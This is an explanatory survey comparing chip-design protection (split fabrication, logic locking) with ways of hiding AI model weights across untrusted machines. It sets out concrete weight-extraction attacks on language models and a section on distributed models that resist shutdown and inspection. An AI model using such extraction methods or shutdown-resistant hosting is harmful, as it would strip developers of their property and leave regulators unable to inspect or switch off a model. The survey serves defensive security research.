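An attacker might need less compute if they kept the stolen weights fixed and trained only the missing transforms. Fifteen missing matrices of the size used in Llama-3.2-1B would contain about 63 million numbers, roughly 6 percent as many as a model with a billion weights. Long and colleagues tested fine-tuning the stitched weights but do not report testing this narrower attack. A better method can make a large difference, as the network-flow attack did against split chips.

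An attacker might also calculate a missing transform from the activations. In the example with two weights, suppose the attacker inputs 1 twice and sees 10 pass between the stages the first time and 20 the second. The missing transform must be 20 / 10 = 2. The same approach works with matrices if the attacker sees enough activations from identical inputs at both times, and it would need almost no training.

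Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the network handles a huge variety of inputs and sends them to replicas at random. An attacker who controlled an earlier stage could instead send the same false activations twice, but the researchers expect other participants to notice the unusual numbers and expel the attacker.

Long and colleagues' argument is more convincing for training than for inference. During training, the weights keep changing and an outsider does not choose the examples. Once the model is on sale, an attacker who controls a node can also be a customer and submit the same prompts as often as necessary. With ten replicas, about one in ten of those requests would pass through the attacker's node. Because the prompts can be ordinary, checking activations for strange values might not catch them. Long and colleagues do not test this version of the attack, which seems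 to be the most serious gap in their case.

They ran all their experiments on a single machine, so the added delay on a real network could differ from their estimate. They used models with up to about 1.5 billion weights and did not test attacks that use timing or other side effects of the hardware. Pluralis also has a commercial interest in the result. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $7.6 million in a round led by CoinFund and Union Square Ventures. Variant, whose essay compares AI developers to chip foundries, also invested.

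Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* describes a network in which each device hosts one stage of the model and several devices hold copies of each stage. In September 2026 the network trained a model with 13 billion weights on 62.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is good evidence that pipeline training can work between strangers over the internet, but it does not test whether a determined participant could steal the model.

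### A coalition with most of the layers

Transforms do not protect against participants who hold neighboring stages at the same time, because those stages must be compatible for the model to run. Long and colleagues therefore assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls far fewer nodes than running the model requires. They acknowledge that security weakens if a large share of participants are dishonest.

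That share can be well below half, because a coalition needs only one replica of each stage. With ten replicas and random assignment, a coalition with 10 percent of the nodes would hold about 65 percent of the stages at any given time. With 20 percent of the nodes, it would hold about 89 percent and have a 40 percent chance of holding all eight at once.

A smaller network of known companies would solve the problem of false identities but give each member a larger piece of the model. If four companies each held a quarter of the layers, any three together would lack only one quarter. They might not need to recover it, because a transformer can often work without some of its layers.

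Each layer adds something to a running total, so removing a layer that adds little may not change the result much. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tested this on open models with up to 70 billion weights. They looked for the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input, deleted it, and connected the layers on either side. They then repaired the mismatch with a small amount of fine-tuning. Each experiment ran on one data center processor.

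Llama-2-70B, Meta's largest model of that generation, could lose up to about half its layers before its scores on general-knowledge questions collapsed to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35 percent for Mistral-7B and 20 percent for the Qwen models. Simply removing the deepest layers, except for the last one, worked about as well after repair.

But scores on grade-school math problems and a test of common-sense reasoning fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers, and the model got steadily worse at predicting text in general. A coalition with most of the layers might therefore get a model that still knows a great deal but reasons worse than the original. The final layer seemed especially important, and the researchers concluded that one should never remove it.

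A coalition cannot choose which layers it lacks, and some layers matter far more than others. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed layers one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo barely changes the activations passing through it, so a method based on cosine similarity would rate it as dispensable. Removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66 percent across ten sets of test questions, because later layers amplify its small changes. A layer's importance also varied by task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41 percent of its accuracy on math but only about 1 percent on a coding dataset.

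Hinostroza and colleagues used measured accuracy to choose which layers to remove from Llama-3-8B. With 22 percent of its layers gone, the model still scored above 75 percent on the common-sense test where scores had dropped immediately in the earlier work. Researchers in both studies could choose which layers to remove, though, so a coalition would probably do worse.

Losing a quarter of the layers is within the limit that Gromov and colleagues found for the Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, but beyond it for the Qwen models. Three of the four companies in the example might therefore get a useful model with modest additional training, provided the fourth did not hold a critical layer. They could also fill the gap with new layers and train only those. Long and colleagues recognize this possibility but do not measure how much compute it would take. Two of the four companies would have a much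 harder task, because losing half the layers was near or beyond the limit for every model Gromov and colleagues tested.

A foundry trying to recover hidden wires has less room for error than a model thief. Knowing most of a chip's wiring can help the foundry find a place for a hardware Trojan, but a copied chip with even a few wrong connections may be useless. A copied model can be somewhat worse than the original and still be worth stealing. The thief can also measure progress at every step by testing the model's predictions on any text, while a foundry without an oracle often cannot tell whether a new guess is closer to the right circuit.

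The best protection against a coalition is to keep any likely group of members from holding more than about half the layers, and to give critical layers to the most trusted participants. Hinostroza and colleagues' method could help identify those layers. But a layer that is critical for one task may hardly matter for another, so assigning layers this way would protect some uses of the model better than others.

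### Models that are hard to inspect or switch off

Hiding a model's weights from every participant also hides the weights from safety researchers and regulators. Long and colleagues warn that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights. Someone could use it to host a harmful AI service without fear of takedown or forensic investigation. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behavior, enforce rules for its use, and keep public records of test results. Outsiders could still test the model by sending it prompts, but not examine how it works internally.

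Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of Protocol Learning. A company can shut down a model in its own data centers, but a distributed model keeps running as long as enough nodes remain to hold its stages. In the earlier example, with 10,000 nodes and eight stages of ten replicas each, 9,900 nodes could leave and the other 100 could still run the whole network. Participants would also lose income by leaving, and a profitable model would attract replacements.

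How the network checks participants' work affects how easily outsiders could intervene. If it checks only a sample and fines those it catches cheating, a government could pay the fines and keep submitting bad corrections until it ruined a dangerous training run. Nearly perfect checks with little overhead would make the network more reliable but would also prevent this kind of intervention. Long writes that physically disrupting communications might then be the only way to stop the model.

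Long nevertheless argues that decentralization would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Companies would have less reason to race each other if they could build larger models by pooling their computers. The public could examine the data and training methods, which companies usually keep secret, and smaller countries could own part of a leading model. Nobody would have a private copy of the model, so no individual could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. USV, one of Pluralis's investors, similarly favors several competing AI systems over a single one.

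The argument about racing depends on decentralized networks overtaking the largest companies. Long points out that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors would draw at full power. This shows that payments can attract a lot of hardware, but Bitcoin mining does not use the arithmetic that AI training needs. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, training over the internet has lagged far behind centralized training, with even the largest models trained this way using about 1,000 times less compute. The Decentralization Research Center found in October 2026 that frontier-scale training remained concentrated. For now, these networks are unlikely to relieve much of the pressure on leading companies to race.

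The argument about safeguards is stronger, but it depends on the same secrecy that makes the model hard to inspect. It also holds only if the owners want the safeguards. If most of them profit from a harmful use, a regulator has no single company to hold responsible and no complete set of weights to seize.

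## Dividing a model between a trusted and an untrusted machine

A developer can also divide a model between an untrusted machine that does most of the arithmetic and a trusted one that keeps a small part the model needs to work. This is the closest counterpart in AI to split fabrication. The untrusted machine, which has the faster hardware, corresponds to the FEOL foundry, and the trusted machine, which can be slower, corresponds to the BEOL foundry. The part on the untrusted machine should be useless on its own, but in many published designs it was not, often because attackers could use a similar public model to replace the missing part.

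The untrusted machine is usually the customer's own. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives several reasons for running a model there. Companies want to keep confidential data on their premises, robots and self-driving cars cannot wait for a remote server, and phones now contain AI processors. But whoever controls the machine can normally read the model's weights from memory.

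A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. A developer could run the whole model inside one, but the TEEs in ordinary processors are slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested three image classifiers on a desktop computer. They processed 1.6 to 7.7 images per second inside the TEE and 103 to 495 on the computer's unprotected graphics processor (GPU).

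### Choosing what to shield

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. Designers therefore want to run as much of it as possible on the GPU and shield only the most important weights. Zhang and colleagues reviewed designs published from 2018 to 2023 and found five rules for choosing those weights. They built and attacked one design for each rule, using three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four image datasets, three of everyday objects and one of faces.

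The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker finds a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture, ideally the one the developer started from.
2. The attacker copies the exposed private weights into it and leaves the public weights wherever the private ones are hidden.
3. The attacker sends the protected model some images, fewer than 1 percent as many as its training set contained, and trains the patched-together model to give the same answers.

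The table averages the results over the 12 combinations of network and image set. The last column gives the success rate of a second attack, used to infer whether a particular image was in the private training data. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

| Design | What the TEE shields | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Training images recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 84% | 70% |
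| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 78% | 64% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 79% | 67% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 76% | 62% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 73% | 58% |
| ShadowNet | The steps between multiplications, with the other weights disguised | 78% | 70% |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 24% | 50% |

In the last row, the attacker had the public model and the answers to the queries but none of the private weights, so the difference between 24 percent and the figures above it comes from the exposed weights. Hiding the last layer or the first four layers hardly helped.

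The attack works because developers often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the exposed layers contain much of what the developer added. The hidden layers still resemble their public versions. Attackers on split chips similarly rely on the convention of placing connected gates close together, but distance only narrows the list of possible wires, whereas a public model provides a rough copy of the hidden layers.

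Shielding more of the model eventually works, but to reduce theft to the level in the last row, the TEE had to do between 82 and 95 percent of the computation on average, depending on the rule, which leaves little for the GPU. The amount needed also varied unpredictably. When Zhang and colleagues shielded AlexNet starting from the output end, 39 percent of the computation was enough for two of the image sets, but the other two required all of it. A developer would have to attack each new model to find out where to divide it.

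### Disguising the exposed weights

Unlike the other four designs, ShadowNet gives the GPU nearly all the weights in disguised form, and the TEE corrects the results. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95 percent of the disguised weights by comparing them with a public model. Newer designs apply the same idea to language models with more elaborate disguises.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several of these designs use combinations of the same four operations: shuffling the columns of a weight matrix, multiplying each column by a secret number, changing a small fraction of the entries, and adding a pattern built from a few rows and columns. Designers choose these operations because a trusted execution environment (TEE) can undo their effects with little computation. Adding independent random noise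 to every weight would hide the matrix much better, but removing the noise's effect would take the TEE as much computation as the original multiplication.

These operations leave clues. Suppose a public model has a matrix with the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning changes them to (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The TEE swaps the columns and multiplies them by 3 and 5, so the GPU receives (0.3, 3) and (5, 0.5). The first still points in nearly the same direction as the public column (0, 1), and the second in nearly the same direction as (1, 0), so the attacker can undo the swap without knowing the secret numbers.

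Zhou and colleagues built an attack called Collapse that exploits this weakness. It collects several disguised versions of the same weights as the TEE changes its keys, lines up their columns, and uses the differences between them to remove the added pattern. It then fine-tunes the result on a small amount of data to correct the remaining errors. Collapse produced accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, three defenses published at leading conferences in 2025. The tests covered one image model and three language models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a separate way to break ArrowCloak.

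Zhou and colleagues also proposed two stronger operations that mix the columns and rows. On average, these reduced the stolen copy's accuracy to what an attacker could achieve with queries alone. But Zhou and colleagues tested them only against the original version of Collapse, and do not claim that the operations would stop an attack designed to defeat them.

### Separating the private part before training

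Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers' basic mistake was to train a private model first and look for the sensitive weights afterward, when private information was already spread throughout the model. Their alternative, TEESlice, separates the sensitive weights from the rest before training.

The developer starts with a public model, called the backbone, and never changes its weights. The developer then adds small pieces called slices, which connect nearby layers of the backbone, and trains only these on the private data. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds into. Training begins with many slices and gives each an importance score. The software then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays above 99 percent of the original private model's. When the finished model runs, the GPU performs the backbone's matrix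 multiplications, while the TEE runs the slices and the simpler steps between multiplications.

An attacker who copies everything on the GPU gets only a model that anyone could download. Polla's idea of having the foreign foundry make only a uniform array of transistors followed the same logic, but he expected it to make the chip considerably worse. TEESlice lost only about 0.3 percent accuracy on average for ResNet18 and VGG16.

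It also protected the private part well. Stolen copies averaged 29 percent accuracy, close to the 24 percent for copies of a model kept entirely inside the TEE. Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker use up to 30,000 queries and found no statistically significant difference between the two forms of protection.

TEESlice ran about 5 percent of the computation in the TEE on average. Its often-quoted tenfold saving is relative to earlier partition designs set up to give equally strong protection. TEESlice processed an average of 18 times as many images per second as running the whole model in the TEE, ranging from about 6 times for some tests of AlexNet and ResNet18 to 47 times for one test of VGG16. It was still up to 12 times slower than an unprotected GPU. The GPU's calculations took 3 percent of the running time, and moving data between the GPU and the TEE took 36 percent.

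The method extends easily to language models because many developers already customize them with LoRA, a technique that trains small additional matrices and leaves the main weights alone. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put these private matrices in the TEE and report the same level of protection as shielding the whole model. They also note that the method is cheaper than using high-end GPUs with built-in model protection. In June 2024 one of these, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000, while a consumer RTX 4090 cost less than $2,000.

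TEESlice protects only what a developer adds to a public model. This suits a hospital or a bank that has fine-tuned an open model on its own records. A company that has trained a large model from scratch has no public model to run on the GPU, unless it publishes most of its own model or builds on a weaker public one.

### Keeping the largest components

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a method from Microsoft, can divide a model that has no public backbone. It splits individual weight matrices so that a trusted machine, such as a cloud server or a TEE, keeps a small but important part of each. An untrusted device, such as a laptop or phone, holds the rest and does most of the arithmetic.

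They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

*W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ*

In each component, v is a direction in the input, u is the corresponding direction in the output, and σ measures how strongly the matrix maps v to u. The components are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The trusted machine keeps the first k components, whose sum is the matrix W_C. The untrusted machine gets the sum of the rest, W_D, so W = W_C + W_D.

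For example, this matrix has two components:

| | Matrix | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | [3 1; 1 3] | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |
| Trusted part, W_C | [2 2; 2 2] | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Exposed part, W_D | [1 −1; −1 1] | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

The semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. Without the trusted part, the layer does not respond to the input that originally had the greatest effect.

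The trusted part of a large matrix can be very small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. Each of its components consists of 4,096 numbers for u, 4,096 for v and one for σ, so the 41 largest contain 335,913 numbers (41 × 8,193), or 2 percent of the original. The exposed part is still a full-sized matrix, so the untrusted machine does nearly all the multiplication.

Refael and colleagues tested how much these components matter in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. In each model, removing fewer than ten components from some types of layer in a single block raised perplexity from about 10 to the thousands. When they skipped whole blocks instead, the early ones mattered most and the last ones somewhat less.

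Hiding only the largest component is not enough, because the u directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the v directions. In the example, the exposed part contains only the direction (1, −1), so the missing direction must be (1, 1). The attacker then needs to find only one number, the missing component's strength. Refael and colleagues therefore require the trusted machine to keep at least two components, and they used 50 in one of their main configurations.

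### Masking the messages between the machines

Splitting the weights creates a new risk, because the two machines have to exchange results while the model runs, and the untrusted machine could use those results to work out the weights it doesn't hold. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 8, of which the trusted machine holds 5 and the untrusted machine 3. If the untrusted machine receives an input of 4 and the layer's output of 32, it can calculate that the full weight is 32 / 4 = 8 and the hidden part is 8 - 3 = 5. An attacker can do the same with real matrices by using more inputs and solving a system of equations.

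SLIP prevents this by adding a random mask to the input. All the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around on a clock. If the prime is 101, the calculation could go like this:

1. Before the request arrives, the trusted machine picks a random mask, 99. It calculates the mask's effect on the exposed weight, 3 × 99 = 297, which wraps around to 95.
2. When the input 4 arrives, the trusted machine adds the mask and sends the result, 103, which wraps around to 2.
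3. The untrusted machine multiplies by its part of the weight and returns 6.
4. The trusted machine subtracts 95. The result, −89, wraps around to 12, which is 3 × 4.
5. It adds its own part, 5 × 4 = 20, to get the correct output of 32. It then applies the layer's nonlinear step and masks the result before sending it on.

Every value of the mask is equally likely, so the untrusted machine is equally likely to receive any value from 0 to 100, whatever the real input is. A single message therefore reveals nothing about the input, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The mask also cancels exactly, so it does not reduce the model's accuracy.

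### Measuring whether the split is safe

Masking protects the messages, but the weights on the untrusted machine might be enough to restore the model. Refael and colleagues define three measures of a good split. They write Θ for all the model's weights, Θ_C for the trusted part and Θ_D for the exposed part. A model's risk is its average error on new data.

**Usefulness** compares the original model with the one that an attacker A can restore from the exposed part:

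*κ_A = risk(original model) / risk(model restored by A)*

A κ_A value near 1 means the restored model is about as good as the original. A split is K-useful if κ_A ≤ 1 − K for every efficient attacker, so a high K is good for the developer. If the original has an average error of 2 and the best attacker gets the error down to 8, κ_A is 0.25 and K is 0.75.

**Density** is the share of the weights that the trusted machine has to hold:

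*η = |Θ_C| / |Θ|*

A lower value is better because the trusted machine has less to store and run. Keeping 41 components of every matrix in the example above would give a value of 0.02.

**Safety** means that having the exposed weights gives an attacker no real advantage over just querying the model. One model is an ε-approximation of another if its risk is at most 1 + ε times as high. Suppose an attacker with the exposed weights and query access can build an ε₁-approximation of the original in a reasonable amount of time. The split is safe if an attacker with only query access could build an ε₂-approximation, also in a reasonable amount of time, where ε₂ is about the same as ε₁. Zhang and colleagues made essentially this comparison when they measured stolen copies against the whole-model baseline. This definition allows for attackers who train a copy on the model's outputs, which no way of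 dividing the weights can prevent.

Usefulness and safety are both claims about every possible attacker, so an experiment can disprove them but not prove them. Refael and colleagues tried one kind of attack. They split Phi-2 in five ways and fine-tuned the exposed parts with LoRA for ten passes through Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. For comparison, they did the same for a model with random weights. Before fine-tuning, all five exposed models performed no better than chance. The models were still hard to restore afterward when the untrusted machine did 92 to 97.5 percent of the computation, but recovery became easier as the exposed part grew.

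The test leaves out two advantages that a real attacker might have. One is access to a related public model. If the developer had fine-tuned an open model and then applied SLIP, the attacker could start with the open version of the missing components, much as attackers did with the earlier designs.

The other comes from the geometry of the split. The argument against hiding one component also weakens the protection when the trusted machine hides more. If k components are missing from a square matrix that originally had a full set, the exposed part gives zero for inputs in exactly k directions. The attacker can calculate those directions, as well as the k output directions that the exposed part never produces. The attacker then only has to find how the missing input directions map to the missing output directions, which takes k² numbers. With 41 hidden components, that is 1,681 numbers instead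 of about 336,000.

Rounding in the exposed weights would make the missing directions harder to identify, and the attacker would still need enough queries to work out the missing values. But fitting so few unknowns could be much easier than the general fine-tuning that Refael and colleagues tried, and they do not report testing this narrower attack. Developers could probably counter it by putting false values in the missing directions and having the trusted machine subtract their effect, as chip designers plant false clues in a layout.

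### What the proofs cover

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) provides formal security proofs for the method. The first proof covers an untrusted machine that follows the instructions but tries to extract information from everything it sees. It shows that a simulator given only the model's input, its output and the exposed weights could produce equally convincing messages by replacing each masked message with random numbers. Since the machine could have generated such messages itself, it gains no further information from the real ones.

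The second proof concerns a machine that returns wrong answers. Checking an answer by repeating the multiplication would defeat the purpose of offloading it, so the trusted machine uses a shortcut. In advance, it picks a random row of numbers z and calculates zW_D. When the untrusted machine receives a masked input x and returns an answer y, the trusted machine checks whether zy equals (zW_D)x. Both sides are single numbers, so this takes little work. A wrong answer passes with a probability of 1/p, where p is the prime at which the arithmetic wraps around. With s such checks on each of L layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most

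*L / pˢ*

With 224 layers, a prime of about 2 billion and one check per layer, this is roughly one in ten million. A second check per layer would make it far smaller.

Both proofs guarantee that the trusted weights are protected only if the split itself is safe, which Jain and colleagues assume rather than prove. They rely on the experiments in the earlier paper for evidence, so the case for the whole method's security still depends on the fine-tuning test with Phi-2. They also exclude attacks that exploit timing or other hardware side effects, poor random numbers, or weaknesses in the network.

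The security proof also doesn't cover the less demanding version in the first paper. The proof is for a network in which the trusted machine takes part in every layer and masks all the intermediate results, but Refael and colleagues split only some layers and let the untrusted machine run the others alone. Wherever a series of split layers ends, the trusted machine has to send an unmasked result so that the untrusted machine can continue. The untrusted machine also has the input to that series, so an attacker can study the series separately from the rest of the model.

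If the series were a single layer, the attacker would see both its input and its output and might be able to solve for the hidden weights, as in the example without a mask. Refael and colleagues recommend splitting all the layers in a block, which makes the attack harder. But copying a small part of the model with a known input and output is probably still easier than copying the whole model through queries.

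### The cost of fresh masks

The masks have to be new each time, and the trusted machine has to multiply each one by the exposed matrix, which is about as much work as running that layer. Refael and colleagues acknowledge this work. They estimate that the cloud server would do only 1.5 percent of the operations for a simplified version of Llama 2, but the estimate does not include the full work of preparing a fresh mask. They split 70 of the model's 224 layers. If those layers are about the same size as the others, preparing new masks for all of them would take almost a third as much matrix arithmetic as running the model. The trusted machine would have to do all of it, though it could do so when it is less busy.

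Their estimate of the delay is also too low for two machines connected over the internet. They calculated 150 milliseconds for the device's work, 71 for transferring data and less than one for the cloud's work. The transfer formula counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once, although the machines have to exchange results at each of the 70 split layers in turn. Those delays alone would add up to about 2.5 seconds for each token the model produces. A TEE in the same computer as the GPU would avoid most of the network delay, but it would have less capacity for preparing masks.

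Several TEE systems save computation by preparing a small set of masks at startup and combining them in random proportions for each request. The TEE can then combine the stored results for those masks in the same proportions, without another large multiplication. Saini and colleagues show that this shortcut destroys the masks' protection.

Suppose the system has only one stored mask, (1, 2), which it multiplies by a new random number each time and adds to the activations. If the real activations are (3, 1) and the random number is 4, the GPU receives (7, 9). If the number is 10, it receives (13, 21). An attacker who has worked out the direction of the mask can double the first value and subtract the second. This cancels the mask, so the result is 5 both times, as it is for the real activations. With more stored masks, the attacker has to observe more requests, but some combinations of the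 activations remain unmasked as long as there are fewer masks than activations.

Saini and colleagues used this weakness against a system like TransLinkGuard, which shuffles a model's weights and keeps the correct order in the TEE. They recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about six minutes. The attack also worked on models with up to 405 billion weights and, unlike Collapse, does not need a related public model.

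They also defeated the checks that SOTER and TSQP use to detect a GPU that returns false results. These systems hide test inputs with known answers among the real ones, but they build the tests from a fixed set of ten. An attacker can learn to recognize the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. The check in SLIP-SEC does not have this weakness because its random numbers never leave the trusted machine.

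Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that mask data, send it to an untrusted processor and then remove the mask, but they did not attack it. SLIP's proofs require a fresh, completely random mask each time, but its overhead estimate assumes that the trusted machine builds each mask from 50 noise vectors. If the machine reused those vectors for a layer with 4,096 activations, the proofs would no longer apply, and an attacker could use Saini and colleagues' method to cancel the masks.

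## Locking and camouflaging a chip design

Logic locking lets a designer give an untrusted factory the complete layout and hold back only a short secret key. The designer loads the key into each finished chip, and a chip without the key gives wrong answers. Locking needs no second foundry, so it fits into ordinary manufacturing much more easily than split fabrication. But it protects the design only if the factory can't guess, calculate or read the key, and researchers have found ways to recover the key for most published locks. Camouflaging hides the function of individual gates from a buyer who takes the chip apart, but it usually gives no protection against the factory.

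### One gate and one key bit

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov introduced logic locking in 2008 with a scheme called EPIC, which adds XOR gates to randomly chosen wires. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. In a locked circuit, one input carries the original signal and the other carries a key bit:

| Original signal | Output with key bit 0 | Output with key bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
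| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An XOR gate passes the signal unchanged if its key bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the gate inverts the signal and the rest of the circuit works with a wrong value. An XNOR gate does the opposite, so its correct key bit is 1. A lock with 128 such gates has 2^128 possible keys, far too many to try one at a time.

The designer chooses the key and adds the key gates before sending the layout to the foundry. The foundry can see where each key bit enters the circuit, but not its value. Once the chips come back, the designer writes the key into memory that keeps its contents without power. Each time a chip starts, it copies the key from this memory into registers (small storage cells) connected to the key gates.

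Locking is meant to stop overbuilding. If a customer orders 10,000 chips and the foundry secretly makes 12,000, the extra 2,000 have the right circuits but no key, so nobody can sell them as working parts. The memory that stores the key has to resist anyone who opens a chip to read it, and Knechtel and colleagues noted in 2019 that such memory was still under development. Most schemes also use the same key for every chip of a given design, so one leaked key unlocks all the extra chips.

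### Calculating the key

The early locks relied on the foundry being unable to work out the key. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, tested this with the SAT attack, which queries a working chip with inputs chosen to expose wrong keys. The attack unlocked 418 of 441 circuits (95 percent) locked with six published schemes. A variant could recover some key bits even when it could not find the whole key.

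In *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, Subramanyan wrote that the attack succeeded in many cases even when the lock added 50 percent to the circuit's area. He attributed the weakness of locking schemes to the cost of hardware. A designer cannot give up a large part of a chip to a standard cipher such as AES, so researchers had invented simpler schemes, most of which added a few types of gate in selected places.

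For a commercial product, the need for an oracle hinders the foundry only temporarily, because by the time there is a market for surplus chips, the foundry can usually buy a legitimate chip to use as the oracle.

### Locks that lose one key per query

Designers responded in 2016 with SARLock and Anti-SAT, which make each query as uninformative as possible. SARLock compares the chip's input with the loaded key and corrupts the output only when a wrong key matches the input. For example, a three-bit lock might have the correct key 101. If someone loads 010, the chip gives a wrong answer for the input 010 and the right answer for the other seven inputs. Testing 010 on a working chip therefore eliminates that one key and no others. In the worst case, the attacker needs seven queries to eliminate all seven wrong keys. For an n-bit key, the number is

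*2ⁿ − 1*

With 64 bits, this is about 1.8 × 10^19 queries, which would take 585 years at a billion queries per second. But a chip with a wrong key gives a wrong answer for only one input in 1.8 × 10^19. If it processed a billion random inputs per second, it would make a mistake about once every 585 years, so a foundry could load any key into its surplus chips and sell them.

Designers combined SARLock with an older lock so that wrong keys would cause more errors. Two attacks separate these locks. AppSAT stops as soon as it finds a key with a low enough error rate. *Double DIP* (Shen and Zhou, 2017) introduced an attack that looks for queries eliminating at least two wrong keys at once. SARLock never allows such a query, so the attack ignores SARLock and solves the older lock. Both attacks leave the attacker with a chip that almost always gives the correct output.

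An attacker can also remove or bypass the lock, because SARLock and Anti-SAT leave the original circuit largely intact. In the bypass attack, the attacker loads any key, finds the inputs for which it gives wrong outputs, and adds a little logic to correct them. Anti-SAT contains two blocks of logic that feed an AND gate, whose output is always 0 with the right key and nearly always 0 with a wrong one. Ordinary logic rarely favors one value so strongly, so an attacker can locate the lock by looking for this pattern. More generally, concentrating the errors in a few inputs leaves recognizable structures in the circuit, according to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026).

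Stripped-functionality locking makes removal less useful. The designer changes the original circuit so that it gives wrong answers for certain inputs, then adds a restore unit that corrects them when the right key is present. An attacker who cuts out the restore unit is left with a circuit that still gives the wrong answers. One version changes the output for every input that differs from the key in exactly h bits. With a four-bit key of 0110 and h = 1, those inputs are 1110, 0010, 0100 and 0111. The key length and h determine how well the lock resists removal compared with the SAT attack.

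Its inventors called the method provably secure and had a demonstration chip made in a 65-nanometer process. Other researchers nevertheless found the keys from the structure of the restore logic, using kinds of attack that the proofs didn't cover. In *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking*, Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022) cite one attack that succeeded in about 90 percent of cases without a working chip, and another that unlocked the scheme within minutes.

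Designers can also make each query harder to process instead of requiring more queries. *Late Breaking Results* (2024) describes locks that replace parts of the circuit with lookup tables, small memories that store an output for every combination of inputs. A three-input table can represent any of 256 functions, depending on the eight bits loaded into it. With each query, the SAT solver's problem grows and takes longer to solve.

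### Finding the key without a working chip

Several attacks need only the locked netlist, which a foundry can extract from the layout. The simplest works when a designer always uses an XOR gate for a key bit of 0 and an XNOR gate for a key bit of 1, because anyone who can tell the gates apart can then read the key. Designers try to break the link between gate type and key bit by running the locked circuit through synthesis software, which rearranges the gates and absorbs inverters into them. But the software makes predictable changes near each key gate. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) describes OMLA, a machine learning attack that uses those changes to predict the key bits.

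A different attack, SCOPE, sets a key bit first to 0 and then to 1 and runs the synthesis software on both versions. A wrong value can make some gates redundant, and the software removes them. If one version is smaller, that suggests which value is right. A later attack first generates many variations of the circuit, to give SCOPE more evidence about each bit.

Designers can also lock a chip with multiplexers, which pass one of two inputs depending on the key bit. The designer connects the true wire to either input at random, so the gate itself doesn't reveal the key bit. But an attacker can still estimate which wire is more likely to belong there, much as attackers on split chips look for the likely match for a cut wire. An attack called MuxLink does this by learning what ordinary connections look like, and its accuracy has reached 100 percent on some of these locks.

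An attacker may not need the key to learn what a circuit does. Karn and colleagues tested a program that recognizes types of circuit from their structure. On a standard accuracy measure, it scored 72 percent on unprotected circuits, 60 percent on circuits with an improved XOR lock, 57 percent on circuits with multiplexer locks, and 29 percent on circuits protected with lookup tables. The XOR and multiplexer locks changed only small areas around the key gates and left the rest recognizable.

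### Reading the key from the chip

Engels and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated too much on the mathematics of locking. A foundry has probes, microscopes and the full layout, so it can look for the key inside a working chip. Ordinary encryption keys are difficult to capture this way because a chip reads them from protected memory only when it needs them, then erases them from its registers. A locked chip needs its key the whole time it is on, so the key stays unchanged in the registers and the attacker can take as long as necessary to measure it.

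In this attack, the foundry would first search the netlist for registers that receive data only from memory and load it only at startup. It would then obtain an unlocked chip and probe those registers, from the back of the chip if necessary. Finally, it would try the values it reads on a locked chip to confirm that they work. A better memory would not prevent this, because the foundry reads the key after it has left the memory.

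EPIC included a partial defense that most later schemes omitted. When a chip first starts, it randomly generates its own public and private encryption keys and burns them into fuses. The designer encrypts the locking key with the chip's public key and signs the message. The chip checks the signature and decrypts the locking key with its private key. A message for one chip therefore doesn't unlock another, and someone who learns the locking key by probing a chip still can't forge the designer's signature.

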